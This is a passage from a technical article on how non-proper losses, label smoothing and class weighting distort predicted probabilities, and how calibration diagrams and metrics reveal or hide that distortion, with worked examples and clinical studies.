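The minimiser can jump and also merge different values of η. Suppose someone caps the squared loss at 0.64 so that a few mislabelled cases cannot dominate training. For outputs between 0.2 and 0.8, the capped loss equals the squared loss and passes the stationarity test. But when η = 0.7, the output 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while the output 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192. The minimiser equals η only when η is between 0.36 and 0.64. Above 0.64 it jumps to 1, so all those probabilities get the same output.

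### A proper loss on another scale

If λ is continuous and strictly increasing and runs from 0 to 1, none of these problems arises. For every η, the expected loss falls until λ(q) = η and rises afterwards, so each η has exactly one minimiser and each output is the minimiser for exactly one η. If we report p = λ(q) wherever the model outputs q, the expected loss is smallest only at p = η, so the relabelled loss is strictly proper. The original loss is therefore a strictly proper loss with its outputs on a different scale, which is called a proper composite loss.

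The raw minimiser of the cubed error is not the true probability, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved the same for focal loss. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) notes that a link is only a re-parameterisation, so relabelling the predictions doesn't change the lowest achievable expected loss at each η. For the cubed error at η = 0.8, that loss is about 0.089, whether the best prediction is left at its raw value of 2/3 or relabelled as 0.8.

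Definitions differ on whether a loss whose minimiser jumps qualifies. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* requires a link that is continuous and strictly monotone. The loss with two valleys fails this requirement because its minimiser jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 as η passes one half. It does meet Mey and Loog's basic definition, which requires only a link that gives a distinct minimiser for each η. The looser definition is enough for recovering η from an ideal minimiser.

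The construction also works in reverse. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) starts from a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function (the probability that a random quantity falls below each value) and builds a proper composite loss with that function as its inverse link. The recipe is the same as for the loss with two valleys above, with slopes λ and λ − 1. The distribution function of the normal (bell) curve gives one such loss. This loss differs from the ordinary log loss, although their inverse links look alike.

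Losses with different inverse links are minimised by different raw scores, so changing the loss means changing the conversion to probabilities. *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality* (2025) proves this for smooth, convex losses that depend only on how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Two such losses always share an optimal score if they have the same link and never do if their links differ, provided that the set of problems is rich enough. For example, the exponential loss is e^(−v) when the event happens and e^v when it does not, and the formula gives its inverse link as λ(v) = 1/(1+e^(−2v)). Its best score for η = 0.8 is 0.69, half the logistic loss's 1.39. The ordinary sigmoid wrongly converts 0.69 to 0.67, while the exponential loss's own inverse link gives 0.8.

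### Losses in use that are improper yet proper composite

People make this kind of mistake with real losses. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) points out that practitioners have devised many losses without checking whether they are proper, and identifies several that are not. Users had been projecting the outputs of models trained with these losses so that they were non-negative and summed to one, then treating them as class probabilities. The projected numbers can still be wrong, just as an output of 0.8 from a model trained with the cubed error corresponds to a true probability of 0.94.

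Bao and Charoenphakdee then show that the same losses are strictly proper composite, so the right inverse link recovers the true probabilities from the outputs. They give the general form of this inverse link and demonstrate it in simulations. A user can therefore keep the loss and change only how the outputs are converted to probabilities.

With yes/no events, checking that λ increases from 0 to 1 establishes this. With three or more classes, a prediction is a list of probabilities, and "increasing" no longer has an obvious meaning. For these cases, Bao and Charoenphakdee introduce a condition on the loss called calmness and prove that it is sufficient for a strictly proper composite representation. A calm loss therefore has an inverse link that recovers the true probabilities, but the theorem does not rule out that some losses that aren't calm have one too. *Proper losses regret at least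 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2025) describes calm composite losses as a generalisation of proper losses, in which the minimiser can be a nonlinear function of the true probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves.

### What the relabelling does not settle

All of this concerns the ideal minimiser. A trained model has some excess expected loss, also called regret, and λ does not determine how large an error in the probability goes with a given excess. That depends on the proper loss underneath, whose weight function at p = λ(q) is

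w(p) = (ℓ0′(q) − ℓ1′(q)) / λ′(q).

The cubed error has a weight of 0.75 at a probability of 0.5 and about 10.5 at 0.99, so errors at 0.99 count about 14 times as much as errors at 0.5. They count about 25 times as much under log loss and equally under squared loss. Two losses can have the same λ but different weights, because λ fixes only the ratio of the slopes.

Bao and Takatsu use the excess loss to bound the error in a model's probability. Their bound uses the curve G(η), the lowest achievable expected loss at each η. For any two probabilities, the gap between G at their midpoint and the average of G at the two ends measures how strongly G bends between them. The smallest such gap over all pairs at least r apart is ω(r). If a model's probability is off by r, then ω(r) is at most half the excess loss.

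For the squared loss, ω(r) = r²/4, so the error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess. The exact error is the square root itself. For the 0–1 loss, G is two straight segments that meet at a peak, so ω(r) is zero for small r and the bound gives no useful limit on the error. Bao and Takatsu prove that a bound forces the error to zero as the excess goes to zero if and only if the loss is strictly proper.

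They also show that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the error cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. Log loss and squared loss already achieve this rate, so no other loss in the class can improve on them by more than a constant factor, and many do worse. For example, the proper loss with weight w(p) = 12(p − 1/2)² is strictly proper because the weight is zero only at one point. If η = 1/2 and the excess loss is 0.0001, the error is 0.01 for squared loss and at most about 0.007 for log loss, but 0.076 for this loss, because its excess grows only with the fourth power of the error.

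The square root also determines how much data is needed. Mey and Loog prove that the relabelled output converges to η as the sample grows, provided that the family of models contains η after relabelling and the excess loss goes to zero. For the squared loss, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most the excess divided by ε², and for log loss the bound is half that. Under typical guarantees, the excess shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n for n training cases. Halving the error requires cutting the excess to a quarter, which takes between 4 and 16 times as much data.

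The requirement on the family of models is stricter than it looks, since two losses with nearly the same inverse link can fit the same family differently. In an example from Mey and Loog, the model is a straight line in one feature x, and the true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 3. Under the squared hinge loss, the line 2x − 1/3 is optimal, and converting its scores and cutting off the results at 0 and 1 gives all three probabilities exactly. The squared loss has the same inverse link between −1 and 1, and some people apply the same cut-off to it. But it penalises the line's score of 5.67 at x = 3, although the event is certain there. Its best line is much flatter and gives 0.04, 0.28 and, after the cut-off, 1.

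## When the raw output is calibrated anyway

Calibration is a weaker condition than matching η, so for some populations a non-proper loss can move predictions away from η and still leave them calibrated. But every non-proper loss gives miscalibrated predictions on at least one population.

### Only strictly proper losses guarantee calibration

When a model can output any function of its features, every minimiser of the average loss is calibrated on every population if and only if the loss is strictly proper. This assumes that the expected loss has a minimum at every η, which is true whenever the partial losses are continuous.

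The minimiser of a strictly proper loss outputs the true probability η on almost every case, so the cases given the output q all have true probability q. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes this as the strongest form of probabilistic calibration.

Conversely, suppose the loss is not strictly proper. Then for some true probability η₀, the expected loss has a minimiser q₀ that differs from η₀. If every case in a population has true probability η₀, a model that always outputs q₀ has the lowest possible average loss but is miscalibrated, because the event happens a fraction η₀ of the time. With the cubed error and η₀ = 0.8, the model outputs 2/3 on every case, but the event happens in 80% of them.

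With the cubed error, the same miscalibration appears in any population with a noticeable share of cases at η = 0.8, even if the other cases differ. This is because no other true probability has the minimiser 2/3.

Requiring every minimiser to be calibrated excludes losses that are proper but not strictly proper. Under the 0–1 loss, for example, 0.8 and 0.51 are both minimisers when η = 0.8, but only 0.8 is calibrated. If we require only that each population has some calibrated minimiser, the losses that qualify are exactly the proper ones. This follows from the same one-probability population, where a calibrated model must output η₀, so η₀ must be a minimiser.

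A user usually has only one population. The ideal minimiser is calibrated on that population if, for each output q that occurs, the average η among cases with that output is q. This can happen because every such case has η = q, or because the cases have different values of η that average to q.

### Fixed points

A true probability η is a fixed point if λ(η) = η, meaning that predicting η minimises the expected loss. If λ is continuous and strictly increasing from 0 to 1, each output comes from a single η, so the ideal minimiser is calibrated exactly when every η in the population is a fixed point.

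The cubed error has three fixed points: 0, 1/2 and 1. It is therefore calibrated on a population where each case is either certain or a coin toss. Certain cases are less exotic than they sound. If the features settle the answer, as in clear photographs of cats and dogs, η is 0 or 1 for every case, and even the absolute loss has a calibrated ideal minimiser. (A trained model can be far from ideal on such data, and its overfitting may add to the loss's distortion or partly cancel it.)

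An η near a fixed point does not guarantee a nearly calibrated output. Minimizing the cubed error gives an output whose odds are the square root of the true odds. This moves 0.52 only to 0.51, but it moves 0.01 to 0.09, even though 0 is a fixed point. A model for a rare disease would therefore give patients with a 1% risk an output of 9%.

Some losses have a whole interval of fixed points. The squared loss capped at 0.64 leaves every η between 0.36 and 0.64 unchanged, so a model trained with it is calibrated on data such as games between well-matched teams. If the same model is trained on a league with some lopsided games, it outputs 1 for games with η = 0.7. Good calibration on one population is therefore weak evidence that the loss gives calibrated outputs on others.

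### Merged cases that average to their output

Suppose someone wants to discourage confident predictions and adds a penalty to the squared loss:

ℓ1(q) = (1−q)² + c·|q − 1/2| and ℓ0(q) = q² + c·|q − 1/2|, with c = 0.2.

The expected loss is (q−η)² + η(1−η) + 0.2·|q − 1/2|. Above q = 1/2 its slope is 2(q−η) + 0.2, which is zero at q = η − 0.1, so this is the minimiser when η is above 0.6. By symmetry, the minimiser is η + 0.1 when η is below 0.4. For η from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected loss falls until q = 1/2 and rises afterwards, so the minimiser is 1/2.

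| True probability η | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Suppose half of 1,000 cases have η = 0.4 and half have η = 0.6, and the model outputs 0.5 on all of them. The event happens 200 + 300 = 500 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't distinguish the two groups.

The calibration depends on the mix of cases. With 700 cases at η = 0.6 and 300 at η = 0.4, the output is still 0.5, but the event happens in 54% of cases. Adding cases with η = 0.8 also breaks calibration, since their output is 0.7.

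Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that if a calibrated output is all one knows about a case, the best policy is to treat it as the true probability. Suppose the decision loss is 0.55 for a false alarm and 0.45 for a miss, so that one should act only when the probability exceeds 0.55. With the merged output of 0.5, one never acts, and the 500 misses give a total loss of 225, compared with 275 for acting on every case. But someone who knew η would act only on the 0.6 cases, for a total loss of 200, so merging adds 25 to the loss.

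A loss that gives cases with different true probabilities the same output can be calibrated by coincidence only if that output is strictly between 0 and 1. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if all of them do, so a loss that sends every probability above 3/4 to 1 is miscalibrated if any of those cases is uncertain. The same argument applies at 0. Merging at an output in between requires a kink or a flat spot in the partial losses.

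A calibration check cannot detect that a model gives the same output to cases with different true probabilities if that output is right on average, and often no other test on outcomes can either. Gao and colleagues consider data so varied that the same features almost never appear twice. If a model outputs 0.5 on every case, no test on such data can reliably tell whether each case really is a coin toss or the outputs are off by more than 0.25 on average. This is because the outcomes also look just like coin tosses when a random half of the cases are certain to be "yes" and the rest are certain to be "no".

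They also simulated 20,000 documents with known true probabilities and fitted a logistic regression, which was too simple for the task. It was almost calibrated, with an error of 0.008 on their measure, but its outputs differed from the true probabilities by 0.127 on average. Always predicting the base rate gave an average difference of 0.202.

### Reading the distortion from a reliability diagram

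If each true probability η gives a different output, all cases with output q have true probability λ(q), so the event happens in a fraction λ(q) of them. The reliability diagram of the ideal minimiser is therefore the graph of λ over the outputs it produces. Where several true probabilities share an output, the height of the point is the average η of the cases with that output.

For the penalised squared loss, the diagram has two lines parallel to the diagonal, 0.1 below it on the left and 0.1 above it on the right. A single point lies between them at q = 0.5, at a height between 0.4 and 0.6 that depends on the mix.

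Three patterns are worth learning to recognise. The table gives the observed frequency at four outputs for one loss of each kind.

| Distortion | Example loss | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing towards 1/2 | Cubed error | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Stretching away from 1/2 | Squared plus absolute loss | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| One-sided shift upwards | Squared loss, ℓ1 multiplied by 4 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

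Squeezing gives the S-shaped curve of an underconfident model, and stretching gives the reversed S of an overconfident one. A shift in one direction puts the whole curve below the diagonal if the outputs are too high, and above it if they are too low.

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, produced all these shapes deliberately. They started from a fairly well calibrated forecast of the number of earthquakes in each cell of a grid over Italy. Multiplying the forecast by 4 moved the curve well below the diagonal, and dividing it by 4 moved most of the curve well above. To make an overconfident version, they divided the forecasts up to 0.00001 by 4 and multiplied the larger ones by 4, which gave the reversed S. The curve can evidently cross the diagonal far from 1/2.

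The S shape is visible only if the outputs cover both sides of the crossing. At an output of 0.2, the observed frequency is 0.06 for both the cubed error and the one-sided loss in the table. In a population where all risks are low, squeezing therefore looks like a one-sided shift. Correcting it by scaling every output down would further lower the outputs for any later high-risk patients, which are already too low.

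Medical statisticians often summarise the curve with the slope and intercept from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the outputs. According to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), the calibration slope should be 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too moderate. The intercept should be 0, and a negative one means the predictions are too high overall.

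The cubed error has a slope of exactly 2, because λ squares the odds. The one-sided loss in the table divides the odds by 4, so it has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −ln 4, or about −1.39. Real models often combine these patterns. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 Austrian patients, so its predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. They warn that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 do not guarantee that the curve is near the diagonal.

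Readers should check the axes before interpreting any of these shapes. Many machine learning papers plot how often the model's top answer is right against the model's confidence in that answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in such a plot, an underconfident model's curve always lies above the diagonal instead of forming an S.

A confidence plot can also completely hide a one-sided shift. Suppose 320 cases have η = 1/2 and 680 have η = 1/17. The one-sided loss gives them outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, so the model is always 80% confident in its predicted answer. It is right on 160 of the first group and 640 of the second, or 80% of all 1,000 cases. The confidence plot therefore shows perfect calibration, but the outputs are too high by 0.30 in the first group and 0.14 in the second, and the ECE for the event is 0.19.

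*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cancellation by splitting the calibration error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part. In this example each part is 0.096, whereas under the cubed error all of the calibration error is underconfidence. The split assumes that no output is exactly 1/2, where the model prefers neither answer. The penalised squared loss violates this assumption whenever it merges cases at 1/2.

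Since λ follows from the partial losses, one can draw it over a measured reliability diagram. Points that follow the line suggest that the loss explains the miscalibration, while departures from it suggest another cause, such as overfitting or a model that is too simple.

### Coarse bins and noisy estimates

Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin, as in the rain model's middle bin. This can only happen if the curve crosses the diagonal there, so we can use λ to decide where to put the bin edges. For the cubed error, the only crossing between 0 and 1 is at 1/2, so two bins that meet there capture the whole ECE, apart from sampling noise. Three equal bins are worse than two because the middle one covers gaps of up to 0.13 on either side of 1/2, which cancel if the outputs are spread symmetrically. The usual 15 equal bins also include one centered on 1/2, but it is much narrower.

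When miscalibration has other causes, the calibration curve may cross the diagonal many times. Chatterjee and Barber construct a case in which the gap switches between +c and −c over m full cycles. They show that K bins capture at most a share K/m of the squared error, so 10 bins capture at most 40% of it when m = 25. Their bin-free measure captures nearly all of it when there are many more cases than cycles.

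Using more bins adds noise to the measured calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread outputs, Chatterjee and Barber calculate that the measured squared error averages about K/(6n) for K bins and n cases. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases that is 0.0025, the same as if every output were off by 0.05. The penalised squared loss, with a typical gap of 0.1, would stand out from this noise, but a loss that moved predictions by 0.03 would not.

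Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends it as a stable alternative to ordinary reliability diagrams, and Brehmer and colleagues use it for the earthquake forecasts. The method sorts the cases by output, puts each in its own bin, and merges neighbouring bins whenever the observed frequency falls from one to the next, until it never falls. This assumes that a higher output never means a lower true frequency, which is true for the ideal minimiser of any loss that preserves the order of η.

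Berta and colleagues instead fit a correction on one part of the test data and measure how much it helps on the rest. On average, the result is no greater than the true calibration error. They tested the method on 176 real yes/no classifiers, redrawing the labels from known probabilities so that they could calculate the true error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same cases overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of their method. Their default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true error.

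A test aimed at a known distortion needs fewer cases than a general one. Suppose an ideal cubed-error model has outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we have 1,000 cases. The statistic in Chatterjee and Barber's large-sample test then averages between 1.7 and 2. The threshold for rejecting calibration at the 5% level is 1.64, so the test would often miss the problem. The calibration slope would be about 2 with a standard error of 0.13, nearly eight standard errors above 1, the slope for a calibrated model.

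### Errors that cancel in the average

Comparing the average output with the overall event rate is the weakest check. If half the cases have η = 0.2 and half have η = 0.8, the cubed-error model outputs 1/3 and 2/3, which average 0.5, the same as the event rate. The check catches a one-sided shift but can miss squeezing and stretching.

Any measure that lets positive and negative gaps offset each other has this weakness. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) examines a statistic called ABC, which can be negative, and concludes that a smaller value does not mean better calibration. The squared version can rank models, but its ranking can differ from the one given by the miscalibration part of a proper loss. The choice of measure may therefore change which of two losses appears to distort probabilities more.

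### Few cases in the affected range

ECE weights each calibration gap by its share of the cases. Suppose 970 of 1,000 cases have η between 0.36 and 0.64, and the other 30 have η = 0.7. Under the capped squared loss, the 970 are calibrated and the 30 get an output of 1, although the event happens in only 21 of them. The ECE is 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009, which looks excellent. But someone who acts only on outputs above 0.9 would act on only those 30 cases, where the output is 0.3 too high.

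Bins with equal numbers of cases don't solve this when most forecasts are close to zero, because they lump the few high probabilities into one misleadingly broad bin. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) has such forecasts, and limits each bin to a width of 0.1.

A bin with few cases is noisy, so the diagram should show how far a calibrated model's points would stray from the diagonal. Brehmer and colleagues draw a band that, at each point, contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecast would produce. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration slope and intercept.

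### Accuracy and ranking measures

Accuracy doesn't change when a loss shifts outputs without moving any across 1/2. The AUC is the probability that a random case with the event gets a higher output than a random case without it, so it depends only on the order of the outputs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects that the AUC therefore ignores calibration entirely.

In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), raising a classifier's probabilities to powers between 0.2 and 5 did not change the AUC. The squared loss was lowest near a power of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

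Miscalibration can have large consequences. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, using QRISK2 would lead to treatment for 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 206 using NICE Framingham.

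AUC does react to merging, which calibration error can miss. Here are three ideal models for the population split evenly between η = 0.4 and η = 0.6:

| Model | Outputs | ECE | Accuracy | AUC | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.40, 0.60 | 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.2400 |
| Squared loss with penalty | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Cubed error | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.2424 |

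Only the squared loss is worse for both distorted models, because it is strictly proper, but a single score can't separate the two problems. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. The plot of predicted probabilities is the easiest way to spot merging. Under the penalised squared loss, it would show a spike at 0.5 and no outputs above 0.9 or below 0.1.

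## Losses that shift, stretch or squeeze probabilities

For several popular losses, the inverse link is simplest in terms of odds, which are 4 for a true probability of 0.8.

### Powers of the error

For a loss |y−q|^a with a > 1, such as the cubed error, the partial losses (1−q)^a and q^a have slopes −a(1−q)^(a−1) and a·q^(a−1). The factor a cancels in the inverse link, which leaves

λ(q) = q^(a−1) / (q^(a−1) + (1−q)^(a−1)).

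The odds of η therefore equal the odds of q raised to the power a−1, so the minimiser's odds are the odds of η raised to the power 1/(a−1). For a = 3 this is the square root, which takes η = 0.8 to an output of 0.67, as before. For a = 1.5 it is the square, which takes the same η, with odds of 4, to odds of 16, an output of 0.94.

| Power a | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser when η = 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
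| Minimiser when η = 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Under the cubed error, the loss for missing by 0.9 is 729 times the loss for missing by 0.1, which pushes predictions away from 0 and 1. The ratio is 81 for the squared loss and only 27 for a = 1.5. People choose a power below 2 when they don't want a few odd or mislabelled cases to dominate the fit, but this makes the predictions overconfident. At a = 1 the exponent 1/(a−1) becomes infinite and the loss is the absolute loss. When a is below 1, the expected loss is concave, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1.

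The calibration slope of the ideal model is a−1, so it is 0.5 for a = 1.5.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Let p be the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Generalised cross-entropy is (1−p^k)/k, with k between 0 and 1. It approaches log loss as k goes to 0, and at k = 1 it is 1−p, the absolute loss.

The partial losses are ℓ1(q) = (1−q^k)/k and ℓ0(q) = (1−(1−q)^k)/k, with slopes −q^(k−1) and (1−q)^(k−1). The inverse link is

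λ(q) = q^(1−k) / (q^(1−k) + (1−q)^(1−k)),

so the minimiser has the odds of η raised to the power 1/(1−k). With k = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, and odds of 4 become about 102. A true probability of 0.8 therefore gives an output of 0.99.

People usually accept this because of noisy labels. Suppose a label is wrong and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The slope of log loss there is −100, so this example strongly affects training. With k = 0.7 the slope is about −4.

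The inverse exists for every output, but rounding the outputs can make it inaccurate. True probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give outputs of 0.990, 0.9993 and 0.99995, so outputs stored to two decimals no longer distinguish 0.90 from 0.95. It is better to keep the score before the sigmoid, which is the log-odds, and multiply it by 1−k.

A power loss with a = 2−k has the same inverse link as generalised cross-entropy. For example, k = 0.5 and a = 1.5 both square the odds. But the two losses have different weight functions. An error at a probability of 0.99 counts about a third as much as an equal error at 0.5 under generalised cross-entropy with k = 0.5, but only about 1/136 as much under the power loss with a = 1.5. The power loss is therefore likely to leave larger errors near 0 and 1 after conversion with the same formula.

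### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps log loss and changes the labels. With strength α, a label of 1 becomes 1−α/2 and a label of 0 becomes α/2. Log loss has its minimum at the average label, so the minimiser is

q = η(1−α/2) + (1−η)·α/2 = (1−α)η + α/2.

With the common choice α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.77. The largest shift is 0.05, at η = 0 and η = 1, but a shift of that size is large relative to a low probability. For a disease with a 1% risk, the output is 5.9%, almost six times the true risk.

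The inverse, λ(q) = (q−α/2)/(1−α), is linear and gives valid probabilities only for outputs between α/2 and 1−α/2. With α = 0.1, an output of 0.97 gives 1.02, because 0.97 does not minimise the expected loss for any true probability. A trained network can still output 0.97, since its last step does not prevent it and its fit is imperfect. Capping the result at 1 gives a valid probability, but the output is not evidence that the outcome is certain.

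This happens because ℓ1 stops falling at 1−α/2. When the event happens, an output of 0.95 has a loss of 0.199 and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.240. The earlier guarantee that λ stays between 0 and 1 relied on ℓ1 falling throughout, so it no longer applies.

In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) write the smoothed loss as a weighted sum of ordinary log loss, with weight 1−α, and a term that pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, with weight α. Each of the C classes receives α/C of the smoothing, so the pull is towards 1/C, which equals 1/2 only for yes/no events.

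Label smoothing has the same effect on the minimiser as randomly flipping labels. In *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019), each label flips with probability ρ, so the event is recorded with probability (1−2ρ)η + ρ. Setting ρ = α/2 gives the smoothing formula. A model that minimises log loss on data with 5% of labels flipped therefore gives the same outputs as one that minimises it with α = 0.1 smoothing on clean data.

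In their example, η = 0.2 and 30% of labels flip, so the model outputs 0.38. Someone who should act only above 0.25 now acts, with an expected loss of 0.20 instead of 0.15. Applying the same formula to the threshold gives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.40, which restores the right decision. Smoothing labels that are already noisy moves the output further toward 0.5. With 5% flipped labels and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.74.

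### Smoothing as a cure for overconfidence

Smoothing distorts the ideal prediction, but people use it to improve calibration because the distortion can roughly cancel a real network's overconfidence. Once a network classifies all its training cases correctly, log loss keeps falling as the outputs approach 0 and 1, so the network becomes overconfident on new cases. Smoothing removes the reward for going beyond 1−α/2. If a network would have predicted 0.83 where the truth is 0.80, lowering its target by 0.03 may bring it close to 0.80.

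There is good evidence that this works for overconfident models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three language models on three sets of instructions, with and without smoothing of 0.1, and tested them on three multiple-choice exams. ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, while accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. On MMLU, it fell from 0.113 to 0.073 for Llama 3 8B trained on the Alpaca instructions, and from 0.353 to 0.016 for Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes. (Two of the models have identical figures in one column of the results, which looks like a copying error, but it doesn't affect the pattern.)

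These models choose the next word fragment from a vocabulary of up to 256,000, so α/C is practically zero and the ideal output is 0.9η. Smoothing lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.72 here, but does not raise small probabilities to 5%. The results are therefore weak evidence about a yes/no model for rare events, where the main worry is error at low probabilities.

Huang and colleagues also found much smaller gains for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion one. They argue that a model with a large vocabulary and a small internal representation cannot concentrate its probability on a few words, so it doesn't become overconfident and smoothing has nothing to correct. They conclude that smoothing does not help underconfident models, and the formula suggests that it would usually make them worse.

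Bahavan and colleagues respond to the same limitation by varying the strength from case to case, between 0 and 2α, according to the size of the network's internal activations. They report lower ECE on image benchmarks with accuracy unchanged. However, no single function of the output then recovers η. With two classes and α = 0.1, cases with η = 0.8 could get any output from 0.74 to 0.80.

Another approach is to keep a proper loss for the labels. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, do this because neither label smoothing nor focal loss is proper. They add a penalty to log loss when the model gives different predictions to cases that it represents as similar. (The penalty alone can't identify the right probability, since it is zero whenever neighbours agree, so the sum isn't strictly proper either.)

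They compared this with plain log loss and six other training methods, including label smoothing and focal loss. Their method had a lower log loss on test data than plain training in all eleven settings, but it did least well on raw ECE. After temperature scaling, which divides every score by one fitted constant, it had the lowest log loss in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. The other methods therefore probably improve raw ECE partly by lowering confidence overall, which a correction after training can also do.

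### Class weights and resampling

When an event is rare, a model that never predicts it can look excellent. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. A common response is to multiply the loss on events by a weight c. For any strictly proper loss with weight function w, the slope of the expected loss becomes

−c·η·(1−q)·w(q) + (1−η)·q·w(q).

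At the minimiser this is zero, w cancels, and what remains is

q/(1−q) = c · η/(1−η).

Weighting events by c multiplies their odds by c in the model's output, for any strictly proper loss. A 2% event has odds of 1/49. With a weight of 10, the odds become 10/49, and the output is 10/59, or about 17%. The inverse, λ(q) = q/(q + c(1−q)), turns 17% back into 2%. Only the ratio of the weights on events and non-events matters.

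Resampling has the same effect on the minimiser. Random oversampling repeats events until there are c times as many, and random undersampling keeps only one in c non-events. Both multiply the odds of an event by c at every combination of features. People usually balance the two classes exactly, which makes c the ratio of non-events to events. A case whose risk equals the base rate then gets an output of 1/2.

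The shift can be large. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model by Sanderson and colleagues with a weight of 124/125 on people who died by suicide and 1/125 on the others. This weighting multiplies the odds by 124, so a person with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would get an output of 11%.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* presents a hospital warning system for an event with a base rate of 4.4%. Its designers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they weighted events about 22-fold in the loss, which distorts the ideal minimiser's probabilities in the same way.

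Weighting is also unnecessary if the goal is just to catch more events. Weighting events by c and using a threshold of 1/2 selects exactly the cases with η above 1/(1+c), so one can train without weights and use 1/(1+c) as the threshold instead. The outputs then remain usable at other thresholds.

There are two better reasons to use weights. The first is that the training sample may have a different share of events from the population, as when a study deliberately recruits as many patients as healthy people. If recruitment didn't otherwise depend on the features, a weight equal to the population odds divided by the sample odds makes the outputs calibrated for the population. The second is that the model may be too simple to match η. Compared with plain log loss, a weight of 10 makes errors in the recovered probability count ten times as much near 0, 1.8 times as much at 1/2 and the same near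 1. That might help such a model if the cases of interest have low probabilities.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, is harder to undo. It creates artificial events between an existing event and one of the events nearest to it. This changes both the number of events and where they lie in the feature space, so the odds go up by different factors in different places. Two cases with the same η can get different outputs, and no function of the output alone recovers η.

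### What happened in clinical risk models

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested these methods on ovarian tumours in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They fitted logistic regressions to 2,695 of the women and tested them on the other 674. The training data had 518 malignant cases, so balancing makes c = 4.2 and the formula predicts a calibration intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44. The measured intercepts lay between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, and were about 0.05 without it.

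The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. With a threshold of 1/2, the unbalanced models found about 30% of the malignant tumours, and the balanced ones found about 70% to 75%. But lowering the threshold of the unbalanced models to 0.192, which is 1/(1+4.2), gave nearly the same result as balancing. At treatment thresholds of 0.3 or more, the balanced models did worse than treating nobody, on a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against correct ones.

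They also simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. The table compares the median intercepts with the formula.

| Share of events | Formula for exact balance | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Re-estimating only the intercept on the original training data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 50 cases for 24 predictors. SMOTE also made the calibration slope too low, which a new intercept doesn't correct.

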